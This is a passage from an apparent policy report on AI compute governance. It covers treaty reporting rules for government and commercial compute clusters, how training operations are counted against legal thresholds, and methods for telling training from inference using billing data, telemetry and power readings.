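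By contrast, a state that is party to an AI agreement may itself break it. If a defense ministry trained a model in its own data center, no private person would profit, and the ministry would meet every condition for the exemption. Yet other states might want to know about that training run more than any other. A government could also get the exemption for a civilian project by moving it into a wholly owned company.

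The amount of compute governments hold is hard to estimate because the figures for companies come from revenue reports, investor documents and chip sales, and a military laboratory publishes none of these. Epoch AI's ownership data has a category for China, but that category covers chips sold to companies based there and doesn't indicate government ownership. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that India, Japan and the United Kingdom were looking at ways to build more of their own compute, so public ownership may grow.

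There is a serious case for exempting military sites anyway. States may refuse to sign an agreement that makes them reveal where their armed forces keep valuable machines, and an agreement limited to commercial developers would still cover the companies that train the most advanced public models. But an exemption would give every government a place where it could lawfully put a prohibited training run. Each party would then wonder whether the others had done so, and that suspicion could undermine the agreement even if nobody had cheated.

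A better compromise would be to require reports on all government compute but ask for less detail on military sites. A state might declare the total capacity of its military clusters without giving their addresses or purpose, and report full details for universities and civilian laboratories. The drafter could reuse the tax standard's definition of a government body, but to list who must report. The definition should extend to companies that the state controls but does not wholly own.

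Commercial firms that work for a government need separate reporting rules. Some cloud providers already hold classified government data, so they could technically report a ministry's usage like any other customer's, but secrecy laws would often forbid it. The agreement would have to require each party to change those laws or to include the rented capacity in its own declaration. A private developer that trains a model under a defense contract should report the run as its own.

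None of this gives the other parties an independent source of information, because the authority that collects the declaration belongs to the government that may have broken the agreement. The comparison with bank reporting therefore fails almost completely for state-run compute.

### Declaring large clusters

The main substitute for a cloud provider's report is a declaration by the owner or operator of a large cluster. A declaration works for a company that runs its own data center because it doesn't require a customer or an intermediary.

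The United States started to build such a system under President Biden's AI order of October 2023. The order told the Department of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models. In September it proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register (2024). The order's revocation in January 2025 removed the basis for those rules.

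The rules would have covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. Every quarter, American companies and anyone else located in the United States would have notified the Commerce Department of clusters they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. The department would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

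The reporting burden was small. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or training runs, and that reporting would take all of them together 5,000 hours a year. Quarterly notice also suits this industry much better than the annual cycle of bank reports, because computing capacity can grow quickly. SpaceX's two Colossus sites, for example, grew from about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 1.4 million by the middle of 2026.

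The threshold was probably too high for an agreement on training. An H100 can perform almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and about half as many with 16-bit numbers. The proposal didn't specify which to count, so the threshold was between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s. The table uses the stricter reading and treats each campus as one cluster.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
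|---|---|---|
| Oracle cluster that xAI rented for Grok 2, 2024 | 20,000 | 0.4 |
| Each of two clusters that Meta announced in 2024 | 24,000 | 0.5 |
| Meta's largest cluster, late 2024 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Colossus 1, end of 2025 | 276,000 | 5.5 |
| Project Rainier campus in Indiana, end of 2025 | 470,000 | 9 |

The largest sites of 2025 would have exceeded the threshold several times over. One of Meta's 24,000-chip clusters would have fallen below it, even though the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about four months at the speed and utilization of the earlier example. Commerce wanted reports of any training run of that size. Heim and colleagues also expected the threshold to miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

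A drafter can work out a safer figure from the longest training run that seems plausible:

required peak speed = total operations ÷ (utilization × seconds)

A cluster needs a peak capacity of about 8 × 10^18 operations per second, or 8,000 of the chips in the earlier example, to perform 10^26 operations in one year at 40% utilization. With the threshold set there, many more owners would have to declare their clusters, including some universities and mid-sized cloud providers. They would state each cluster's location and size, which takes far less work than identifying customers.

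The network condition creates another gap. Biden's order set an interim figure of 100 gigabits per second, which the proposal raised to 300. An owner could link two halves of a site more slowly and argue that each half was a separate cluster below the threshold. Slower links make training less efficient, but a developer with a strong reason to hide might accept the loss. It would be safer to count all the AI chips one company controls at a site, however it connects them, and to require the company to declare its total across sites.

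Ownership can be unclear too. Investors or a data center developer may own part of a cluster through a company set up for that purpose, as they do at some of xAI's sites and will at Meta's planned Hyperion data center. Under the American wording, which covered anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster, several parties might have had to declare the same machines, or each might have assumed that another would. The operator should file the declaration, and the legal owner should only have to name the operator.

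Even a complete set of declarations would show only capacity, like a bank report that gives the size of the safe but not the balance. An authority would learn that a company had enough chips for a large training run, but not whether the chips had trained a model, served users or stood idle. The declarations would also come from the owners, who have the most to hide, so the authority would need to check them against other evidence, such as a registry of chip sales or an inspection.

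The American proposal applied to companies, individuals and other organizations, including universities, but did not mention government agencies. The US government wanted the information for its own defense planning and did not need reports on its own clusters. An agreement would also have to name state-run sites explicitly before other states could rely on such a system.

A rule requiring declarations would also have to let the government share their contents with treaty partners. The Commerce Department's proposal treated everything companies submitted as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm national defense. The department could have had a complete list of the country's largest clusters without being free to share it with a treaty partner.

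## Defining the amount of compute to report

A bank balance is a stock, so money in the account on December 31 is still there on January 1. Compute can't be stored, so if a chip stands idle on Tuesday, nobody can use Tuesday's operations on Wednesday. A year-end snapshot would show nothing for a customer who rented 20,000 Nvidia H100s from February to May and then returned them, although that many chips can perform about 8 × 10^25 operations in four months at 40% utilization.

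A drafter can choose among four quantities instead.

| Measure | Who can measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity held: the combined peak speed of the chips a customer can use | Cloud provider, or the operator of a self-hosted data center | How long the customer kept the chips, and whether they did any work |
| Chip-hours used: number of chips × hours | Cloud provider, from its billing records | Differences between chips, idle time, and how efficiently the software ran |
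| Operations performed in a period | Developer; a provider only if it can read the chips' counters | Whether the customer ran one large job or many small ones |
| Operations that went into one model | Developer | Inference, other models, and whatever the counting rules leave out |

Capacity looks most like a bank balance because it exists at a particular moment. Cloud providers also know it early, since they agree on it with the customer before any work begins. But capacity doesn't measure how long the customer uses the chips. A limit of 760 H100s would cover a customer who used 10,000 of them for a single day and performed about 3 × 10^23 operations, but not one who kept 700 of them for three years and performed over 75 times as many.

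Chip-hours take account of time, and cloud providers already count them for billing. Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter these billing data, whereas they could disguise other signals, such as power use, by changing how their software runs. The bill for a reserved machine does include idle hours, but a bigger problem is that chips differ in speed. Worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a peak of 300 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for the newer H100. At those peak rates, an H100 performs more than three times as many operations in an hour as an A100, so a total in chip-hours means little without the type of chip.

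The number of operations performed in a period would be the most direct measure of use. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and a provider with the right software on the machine can read them. Otherwise, it has to estimate the work from electricity use or from the traffic between machines. Electricity use doesn't rise in proportion to the work, so the provider would need to calibrate estimates based on it for each type of chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, notes that current tools can't measure utilization separately when several processes run on one chip. Even a perfect count of operations gives only an upper limit on the compute used by any single workload.

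AI laws mostly use the fourth measure, because lawmakers care more about models than machines. A developer may spend more than a year training one model on chips from two cloud providers and in its own data center, so it may be the only party that can add up all the compute used.

Under a reporting scheme, the cloud provider and the developer should each report what they can see. The provider can report the type of chip, the most chips the customer held at once, the dates and the chip-hours. The developer can report the number of operations that went into each large model.

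### From chip-hours to operations

An authority can turn the provider's figures into operations with two formulas:

upper bound = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

estimate = upper bound × utilization

The upper bound is the work the chips would have done at full speed for the whole rental. Calculating it requires only billing records and the chip's data sheet.

Utilization is harder to estimate. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20% to 60%. Chips lose time waiting for data to arrive from memory, and some calculations can't start until others have finished. If an authority knows nothing about the software, its highest estimate will be three times its lowest.

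A developer can also count from the design of the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The chips first run the data forward through the model to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. They then work backward to determine how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Inference needs only the forward part, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

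The formula fits models that use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of them for each token, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only these active parameters. Which parameters are counted can determine whether a law applies. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25 operations, and counting the active ones gives 3.6 × 10^24. Only the first figure is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. An agreement that adopted the formula without specifying which parameters to count would invite disputes, even between developers and authorities acting in good faith.

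### What the formulas give for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published enough figures to test the formulas. The model is old, but developers have become more secretive since. Erben and colleagues looked at recent reasoning models and found that only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods and compute.

According to Meta, the model has 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and took 30.84 million H100 hours to train. That total is plausible because Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, which would take 78 days to run that many hours, and large training runs usually last two to four months.

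| Calculation | Inputs | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the model's design | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Upper bound with 16-bit numbers | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 × 989 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Upper bound with 8-bit numbers | The same hours at twice the speed | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Estimate with 16-bit numbers | 40% of the 16-bit upper bound | 4.4 × 10^25 |

The first two rows imply that the chips ran at about 35% of their peak speed. A cloud provider that reported only the upper bound would have put the run above 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold, although the run used little more than a third of that.

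Assuming a standard utilization gives a much closer estimate, but how close depends on the utilization chosen. The European Commission lets developers choose their own method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The estimate for Llama is well within that margin at 40% utilization, but at the 50% that the Commission uses in its own examples, it would be 5.5 × 10^25 and fall just outside the margin.

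The third row reflects a separate uncertainty about the length of the numbers. Meta trained mainly with 16-bit numbers, but a cloud provider's billing records would not show that.

A drafter can allow for both uncertainties when setting the provider's reporting threshold. If utilization never exceeds 60%, a customer who performed 10^26 operations must have an upper bound of at least 1.7 × 10^26. Reaching that bound takes 47 million H100 hours with 16-bit numbers, or 23 million with 8-bit numbers. Llama's 31 million hours fall between the two figures.

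A safer rule would set the reporting point at 23 million hours and let the developer show that it used the slower format. This would produce only a few false alarms, because 23 million hours at $3 each would cost about $70 million, and few customers spend that much. Chips that can train with 4-bit numbers would require an even lower reporting point.

### A unit for adding up different chips

Banks can use exchange rates to combine amounts in different currencies. For chips, the nearest equivalent is total processing performance (TPP), the unit used in US export rules. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 with 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 TPP. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the speed doubles while the length halves. An authority could therefore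 add up capacity in TPP, or usage in TPP-hours, without knowing which number format a customer chose.

TPP is less suitable for measuring what went into a model. It counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, but using shorter numbers doesn't reduce a model's abilities to the same degree. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The European Commission therefore counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. An agreement could have providers report TPP-hours and developers report a plain count of operations.

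TPP also leaves out memory. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. When BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China, it set a limit of 21,000 TPP and a second limit on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 was within both limits. It calculates no faster than an H100 but reads its memory considerably faster. A reporting scheme mainly for inference would also need a memory field.

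The export rule of November 2026 sets a capacity threshold in TPP. It requires a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. Running all year at 40% utilization, they would perform roughly 10^25 operations, and renting them for the year would cost about $20 million at $3 per chip-hour.

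Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. This definition is harder to avoid than the network-speed condition in the 2024 proposal on clusters, but companies may still dispute whether two sites operate as a unified whole.

An earlier American rule used TPP on a much larger scale. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration limited most countries to a total of 790 million TPP of advanced chips each from 2025 through 2027 (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). That is about 50,000 H100s each. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

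Thresholds measured in operations are harder to picture than thresholds measured in chips, so the next table shows how many H100s it would take to reach three legal thresholds, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization.

| Threshold | H100s running for 90 days | H100s running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23: the EU's indicator of a general-purpose model | 33 | 8 |
| 10^25: the EU's presumption of systemic risk | 3,300 | 800 |
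| 10^26: California's definition of a frontier model | 33,000 | 8,000 |

A drafter should check conversions from operations to chips before relying on them. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to perform 10^26 operations. Based on the H100's peak 16-bit speed and the same utilization, about 38,000 would be enough, and 60,000 would perform 1.6 × 10^26. If a government used their figure to monitor only clusters of at least 60,000 H100s, a developer with 50,000 could exceed 10^26 operations in under 90 days without being monitored.

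### Which operations count toward a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer, which the Act calls a "provider" (unrelated to cloud providers), then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The rules for counting compute therefore now have financial consequences.

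A developer must estimate the total compute before its main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. Otherwise, the developer must keep counting, because later work on the same model adds to the total and could push it over the threshold long after release.

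California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act adopted the same number. California's definition counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the law by training with integer arithmetic.

| Activity | EU guidance on the 10^25 threshold | California's definition |
|---|---|---|
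| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but counts at least where it changes the model's parameters | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts if the data stay private, including discarded samples | Not named |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Do not count | Not named |
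| Testing and evaluation | Do not count | Not named |
| Training a separate model to score the main model's answers | Does not count | Not named |

Reinforcement learning needs a clearer rule than the EU provides. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the approaches that worked. Producing the attempts can take most of the compute and is technically inference. As a general rule, the European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It also says a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. By that reasoning, all the attempts should count, including the unsuccessful ones, but a developer could argue otherwise.

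The compute used after initial training can be large enough to matter. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute budget for the R1 reasoning model after initial training. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 operations for initial training and the same 20% of its total compute afterward, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25. The model would exceed the EU's threshold only if the later work were counted.

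Synthetic data is training material produced by another model. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate it, because developers can easily move the data between training runs and an auditor may not be able to tell which model produced it. They acknowledged that the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission decided to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not public synthetic data. This rule is easy to apply, but publishing a dataset removes its compute from the total even though the model learns just as much from it.

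Distillation leaves a wider gap. A developer trains a large "parent" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller one, which may inherit much of the parent's ability. The EU guidance leaves the parent's training compute out of the smaller model's total. This is reasonable if the parent has to meet the rules itself. But the EU's obligations apply to models on the EU market, and an agreement between states would have to cover parents that never leave the developer's data center.

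Developers can also combine several finished models into one. Suppose a company trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them in a mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission would count the sum, 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, 10^25, reasoning that the combined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already have. They concede that a developer could use this method to hide compute. An agreement with a strict limit should use the Commission's approach, since overstating a model's abilities does less harm than giving developers a way around the limit.

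The EU is lenient with companies that modify someone else's model. A company normally takes on the duties of a developer only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify Llama without falling under the rules for systemic risk, while a company that used the same amount to train a new model would be covered. The Commission treats the third as an indicator rather than a fixed limit, and expects few modifications to reach it at present. An agreement could remove this difference by applying the threshold for new models to modifications too.

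Leaving out failed runs makes sense for a law about products, because a discarded model can't harm anyone. But if states agree not to start training runs above 10^26 operations, a run that crashes after passing that limit still violates the agreement, and the developer may have learned enough to succeed next time. Developers should list large abandoned runs separately.

Cloud providers can't apply any of these distinctions. Their records include failed runs, tests and inference, so a provider's total for a developer should normally be higher than what the developer declares for its models. If the developer has to state how much compute went to uncounted activities, an authority can at least judge whether the explanation for the difference is plausible.

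### Does compute measure risk?

Tax authorities want to know about money, which banks report directly. Governments ask about compute because they want to know what a model can do and how dangerous it is, but the number of operations is only indirect evidence of either.

Developers train language models to predict the next token in a text, and more compute reliably improves the predictions. Erben and colleagues show this trend across 231 models. But they also found that compute correlates only weakly with average performance over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them. A government worried that models could help people with biological weapons or cyberattacks may care mainly about performance on a few particular tasks.

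Training that uses little compute after the main run further weakens the link between compute and ability. For Tülu 405B, which researchers built on Llama 3.1 405B, one stage of training on preferred and rejected answers took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the original model. Tülu's average score rose only slightly, from 58.2 to 61.2. But Erben and colleagues warn that techniques like this can greatly improve specific abilities with almost no additional compute, and a threshold on total operations would not detect the improvement.

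Developers are also using more compute for inference. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their results. A model trained with modest compute can therefore do better if its users pay for more computation at inference, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Improved methods cause a similar problem, because a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. At the extreme, new techniques could make the operation itself a poor unit. BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simpler arithmetic on 1-bit numbers, used between 9 and 39 times less energy than conventional models. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the training formula could then fall as low as 0.16. That figure is rough because they converted energy savings into operations, but it is fairly clear that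 the number would fall. A developer that trained a large model this way might report a small fraction of the operations needed for an ordinary model of the same size.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these points. Erben and colleagues list them as limitations but still consider training compute the best indicator available before a developer releases a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while tests of dangerous abilities require a trained model. Outsiders can check it without seeing the model or the data. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, but the leading developers have so far tended to use the freed compute to train larger models.

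The threshold would serve as a filter to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. The AI Act works this way. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it has those abilities.

This defense is convincing for a law with a regulator that can correct the filter's mistakes, but less convincing for a treaty that simply prohibits training above a certain amount. Unless the parties to the treaty created an authority and agreed to accept its decisions, no one could rule that a model below the limit was dangerous. Without such an authority, they would need a limit low enough to account for better methods and for improvements that take little compute, and that limit would also prohibit training many harmless models.

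The growth of inference is a reason to measure more compute rather than to give up on measuring it. Heim and colleagues point out that the compute a model uses in operation reflects how many copies are running and how fast they work. A provider's report of a customer's chip-hours covers both training and inference. If developers moved most of their spending from training to inference, the report would still show a large and growing use of compute, whereas a count of training operations would show a decline.

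### How quickly thresholds age

Thresholds set in money also become outdated. The United States has required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972, and the dollar has since lost roughly seven-eighths of its purchasing power, so the rule now covers much smaller transactions in real terms than it did at first. But that change took half a century and went in one direction, and official price indexes measure it every month. Inflation barely affects the Common Reporting Standard, because it has no minimum balance for ordinary new accounts. Taxes also apply to the sum itself, so €1,000 of interest earned in 2016 is €1,000 of income for that year, however prices have changed since.

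Compute thresholds become outdated within years. According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold annually between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest runs become ten times larger in about a year and a half. A threshold that once covered only a few leading models would soon cover many ordinary ones too, which is an argument for raising it.

Better methods are a reason to lower the reporting threshold. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After a little over two years, matching a model that once took 10^26 operations would take less than 10^25. A regulator that wants to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should therefore lower its threshold, while one that wants to keep track of the leading developers should raise it. Erben and colleagues add that society may adapt to abilities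 that were once dangerous, and that an authority can examine only so many models. Both points favor a higher threshold. A price index for compute could not settle how to adjust the threshold, because the right adjustment depends on the rule's purpose.

The EU has already run into this problem with its threshold of 10^25, which dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26 the year before, because they thought 10^25 would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

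The European Commission can change this threshold without new legislation, so the delay does not come from a lack of legal power. Its *General FAQ* states that it must do so when technological developments make it necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note put a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. A treaty would probably adapt even more slowly if every party had to approve each change.

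One way around this is to tie the threshold to the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run and reviewing it twice a year. This would keep the number of reportable models manageable. But such a threshold rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, so it can identify the leading developers but not restrain them. Setting it also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which a developer may have kept secret.

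An agreement could use a relative threshold to decide who must report and a fixed one for anything it prohibits. The fixed threshold should go in an annex that a technical body can amend on a set schedule. Reductions should take effect unless a specified majority of the parties objects. Increases should require the parties' active consent, since setting the threshold too high could allow a training run that nobody can undo.

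Reports should also give the type and number of chips, the hours, the number format where the developer knows it, and the model's size and training data. If a provider reports only that a customer was below the threshold, the report becomes useless once the threshold changes. With these original figures, an authority could apply a new threshold to old reports and find the models it now covers.

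## Finding out what the compute was used for

Unlike a bank's report, a report on compute may have to cover what the customer used it for, since many AI rules apply only to training. A customer that rents 20,000 Nvidia H100s for four months could use them to train a new model or to answer questions from users of an existing one. The bill would be the same either way, so an authority that receives only the number of chip-hours can't tell whether a rule on training applies.

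Cloud providers have other data that could help, but they don't normally see the data that would settle the question.

### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues sorted what a provider could know about a workload into five layers. They relied on interviews and on the privacy policies of large and small providers.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What it reveals about use |
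|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is, and so its line of business |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Whether a large training run was possible |
| Cluster readings | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the cluster running well | Whether the machines worked together, and how steadily |
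| Chip readings | Share of the chip's cores in use, memory traffic | Some providers do | What kind of calculation the chip was doing |
| Code and data | Software, training data, training settings | No | Exactly what the customer did |

Customer details only hint at what the compute was used for. AI developers both train models and run them, so a cloud provider can't tell from a developer's name which of the two a cluster was doing in a given month. Customers can also give false details.

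Billing data are most useful for showing that a customer couldn't have done a large run. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips can perform at most 7.7 × 10^25 operations, at full speed and with 8-bit numbers, so the customer can't have completed a run of 10^26 operations on them. Billing data for a customer who rents 50,000 H100s over the same period show only that such a run was possible.

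Cluster readings show how the machines behaved, which differs between training and inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model in step and keep exchanging results. They typically run at or near their rated power for several days to several months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's electricity demand. Demand for inference varies unpredictably as users send requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers in which inference left about 21% of the available power unused and training left only about 3%, because the training chips all reached their peaks together.

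Network traffic can also help distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues expect a training cluster to exchange little data with the internet during a run, whereas an inference service constantly receives questions and returns answers. Providers already meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

A provider can take these readings for one customer's machines. An inspector with access only to the electricity meter of a whole data center would see the combined power draw of every job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this situation as one dominant training run with smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The inspector has to tell whether the data center is running the dominant training run or inference in its place.

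A provider can collect chip readings itself when it controls the software underneath the customer's. A self-hosting company controls that software too, so an authority would have to take its readings on trust. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, points out that current chips offer few readings that an outsider can rely on. The tamper-resistant monitoring that would fix this does not yet exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

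A cloud provider that could inspect a developer's code and data could answer almost any question about how the compute was used, including which data the developer trained on and whether it ran a particular safety test. But Heim and colleagues consider such direct access unacceptable, and providers design their services to prevent it.

### What providers can see

In April 2024 the Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the US government that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads". It said they have no way of knowing when a customer trains an AI model and would have to rely on the customer to report it. Even if they could watch the software, most would lack the expertise to interpret it.

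BSA was more cautious, writing that providers often don't know in detail what customers store on their platforms, and that they can't tell apart the purposes for which customers use large amounts of compute. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, conceded that a provider normally sees how much compute a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, but said the provider can't see the customer's models, their capabilities or how the customer trains them.

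Heim and colleagues concluded, more optimistically, that providers could probably recognize large training runs without reading any code. They had held six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Interviewees said that providers often already collect cluster and chip readings, and use them to understand customers' workloads and improve the service. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data.

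Much of this disagreement comes from the breadth of the January 2024 proposal, which asked providers for information from very different layers.

| What the proposal asked for | Where the answer lies | Can the provider supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and means of payment | Customer details | Yes |
| Type of chip | Billing | Yes |
| Start and end of the training run | Billing gives the rental dates; cluster readings may show when the work began | Roughly |
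| Number of operations | Billing gives an upper bound | Roughly |
| Training practices | Code and data | No |
| How the customer protects the model from theft | The customer's own security records | No |
| Whether the model could help with cyberattacks | Tests of the model | No |

The trade bodies are right about the last three rows. Heim and colleagues agree that a provider can't verify details such as the training data without access to the customer's code or data. Their claim is about billing, cluster and chip readings, which the trade bodies' submissions barely discuss.

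The two sides also have different providers in mind. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition are small or medium-sized firms. They include web hosts and domain registrars, which have little reason to learn what AI training looks like. Heim and colleagues write about providers with large AI clusters. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so these providers could examine each one.

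One disagreement remains, over BSA's claim about customers' purposes. BSA represents Microsoft and Oracle, which run large clusters, and its claim covers the biggest customers. The interviews don't refute it, because the interviewees described what information they collect and nobody tested whether they could identify a training run from it. But BSA offered no evidence, and its members have a reason to play down what they can see, since they might have to report it.

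The proposal required providers to report training runs they knew about or thought highly probable. This discouraged them from studying their readings, because a provider that did so could take on reporting duties that a competitor avoided by not checking. A rule should instead list the readings that every provider of large clusters must keep.

### Recognizing training from the outside

Training leaves traces that inference doesn't, because the chips also work backward through the model and update its parameters. According to Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), the update is the easiest part to recognize. During the update the chip spends more of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

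Early evidence came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset of 2022, which contains readings from over 3,000 workloads on AI chips. Researchers used it to build classifiers, which learn from examples to sort workloads into categories. The classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that they would be as accurate on a commercial cloud. The researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Such studies also typically covered only a few hardware setups.

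A larger test addressed some of these doubts. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as graphics rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, and recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. Its accuracy was above 99% on ordinary workloads run on a chip model that was not in its training data.

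Rahman and Tajdari detected training on several chips more than 99% of the time. No run used more than eight chips, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. The larger scale may make training easier for a provider to detect, because chips that train a model together exchange data in distinctive patterns. The method works only if the readings are genuine, which is a reasonable assumption when a provider monitors its own machines but not when a company reports on itself.

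Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this weakness by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single H200 instead of reading the chip's counters. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. An authority could own such a probe, and the operator's software couldn't falsify its readings. But somebody would have to install and guard the probes inside the data center, and nobody yet knows whether the classifier would work on other chips.

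A different approach is to check whether a chip does only the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 drew during inference and while idle, and fitted a detector that flags anything unlike those recordings, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches that contained training. Its false-positive rate was 0.6% while the chip generated text and 0.1% while it was idle.

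The test model had only 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That fault is obvious, but with other faults in the recordings, the detector missed training and raised no alarm. An inspector can catch some of these faults by running a known training job and checking that the detector reacts.

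Reinforcement learning makes it harder for all these methods to distinguish training from inference, because it can consist mostly of inference. A classifier might correctly label most of a cluster's work as inference even though the customer was using the cluster to train a model. To find this kind of training, an authority has to look at what the whole cluster is for, and may need to ask the customer whether the results are used to train a model.

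Customers may also disguise their workloads, which makes every one of these methods less reliable.

### When very few jobs are reportable

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if the jobs it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a year, of which 20 are reportable training runs, and its classifier misclassifies 5% of the reportable runs and 5% of the other jobs. It correctly flags 19 reportable runs and wrongly flags 499 other jobs, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct.

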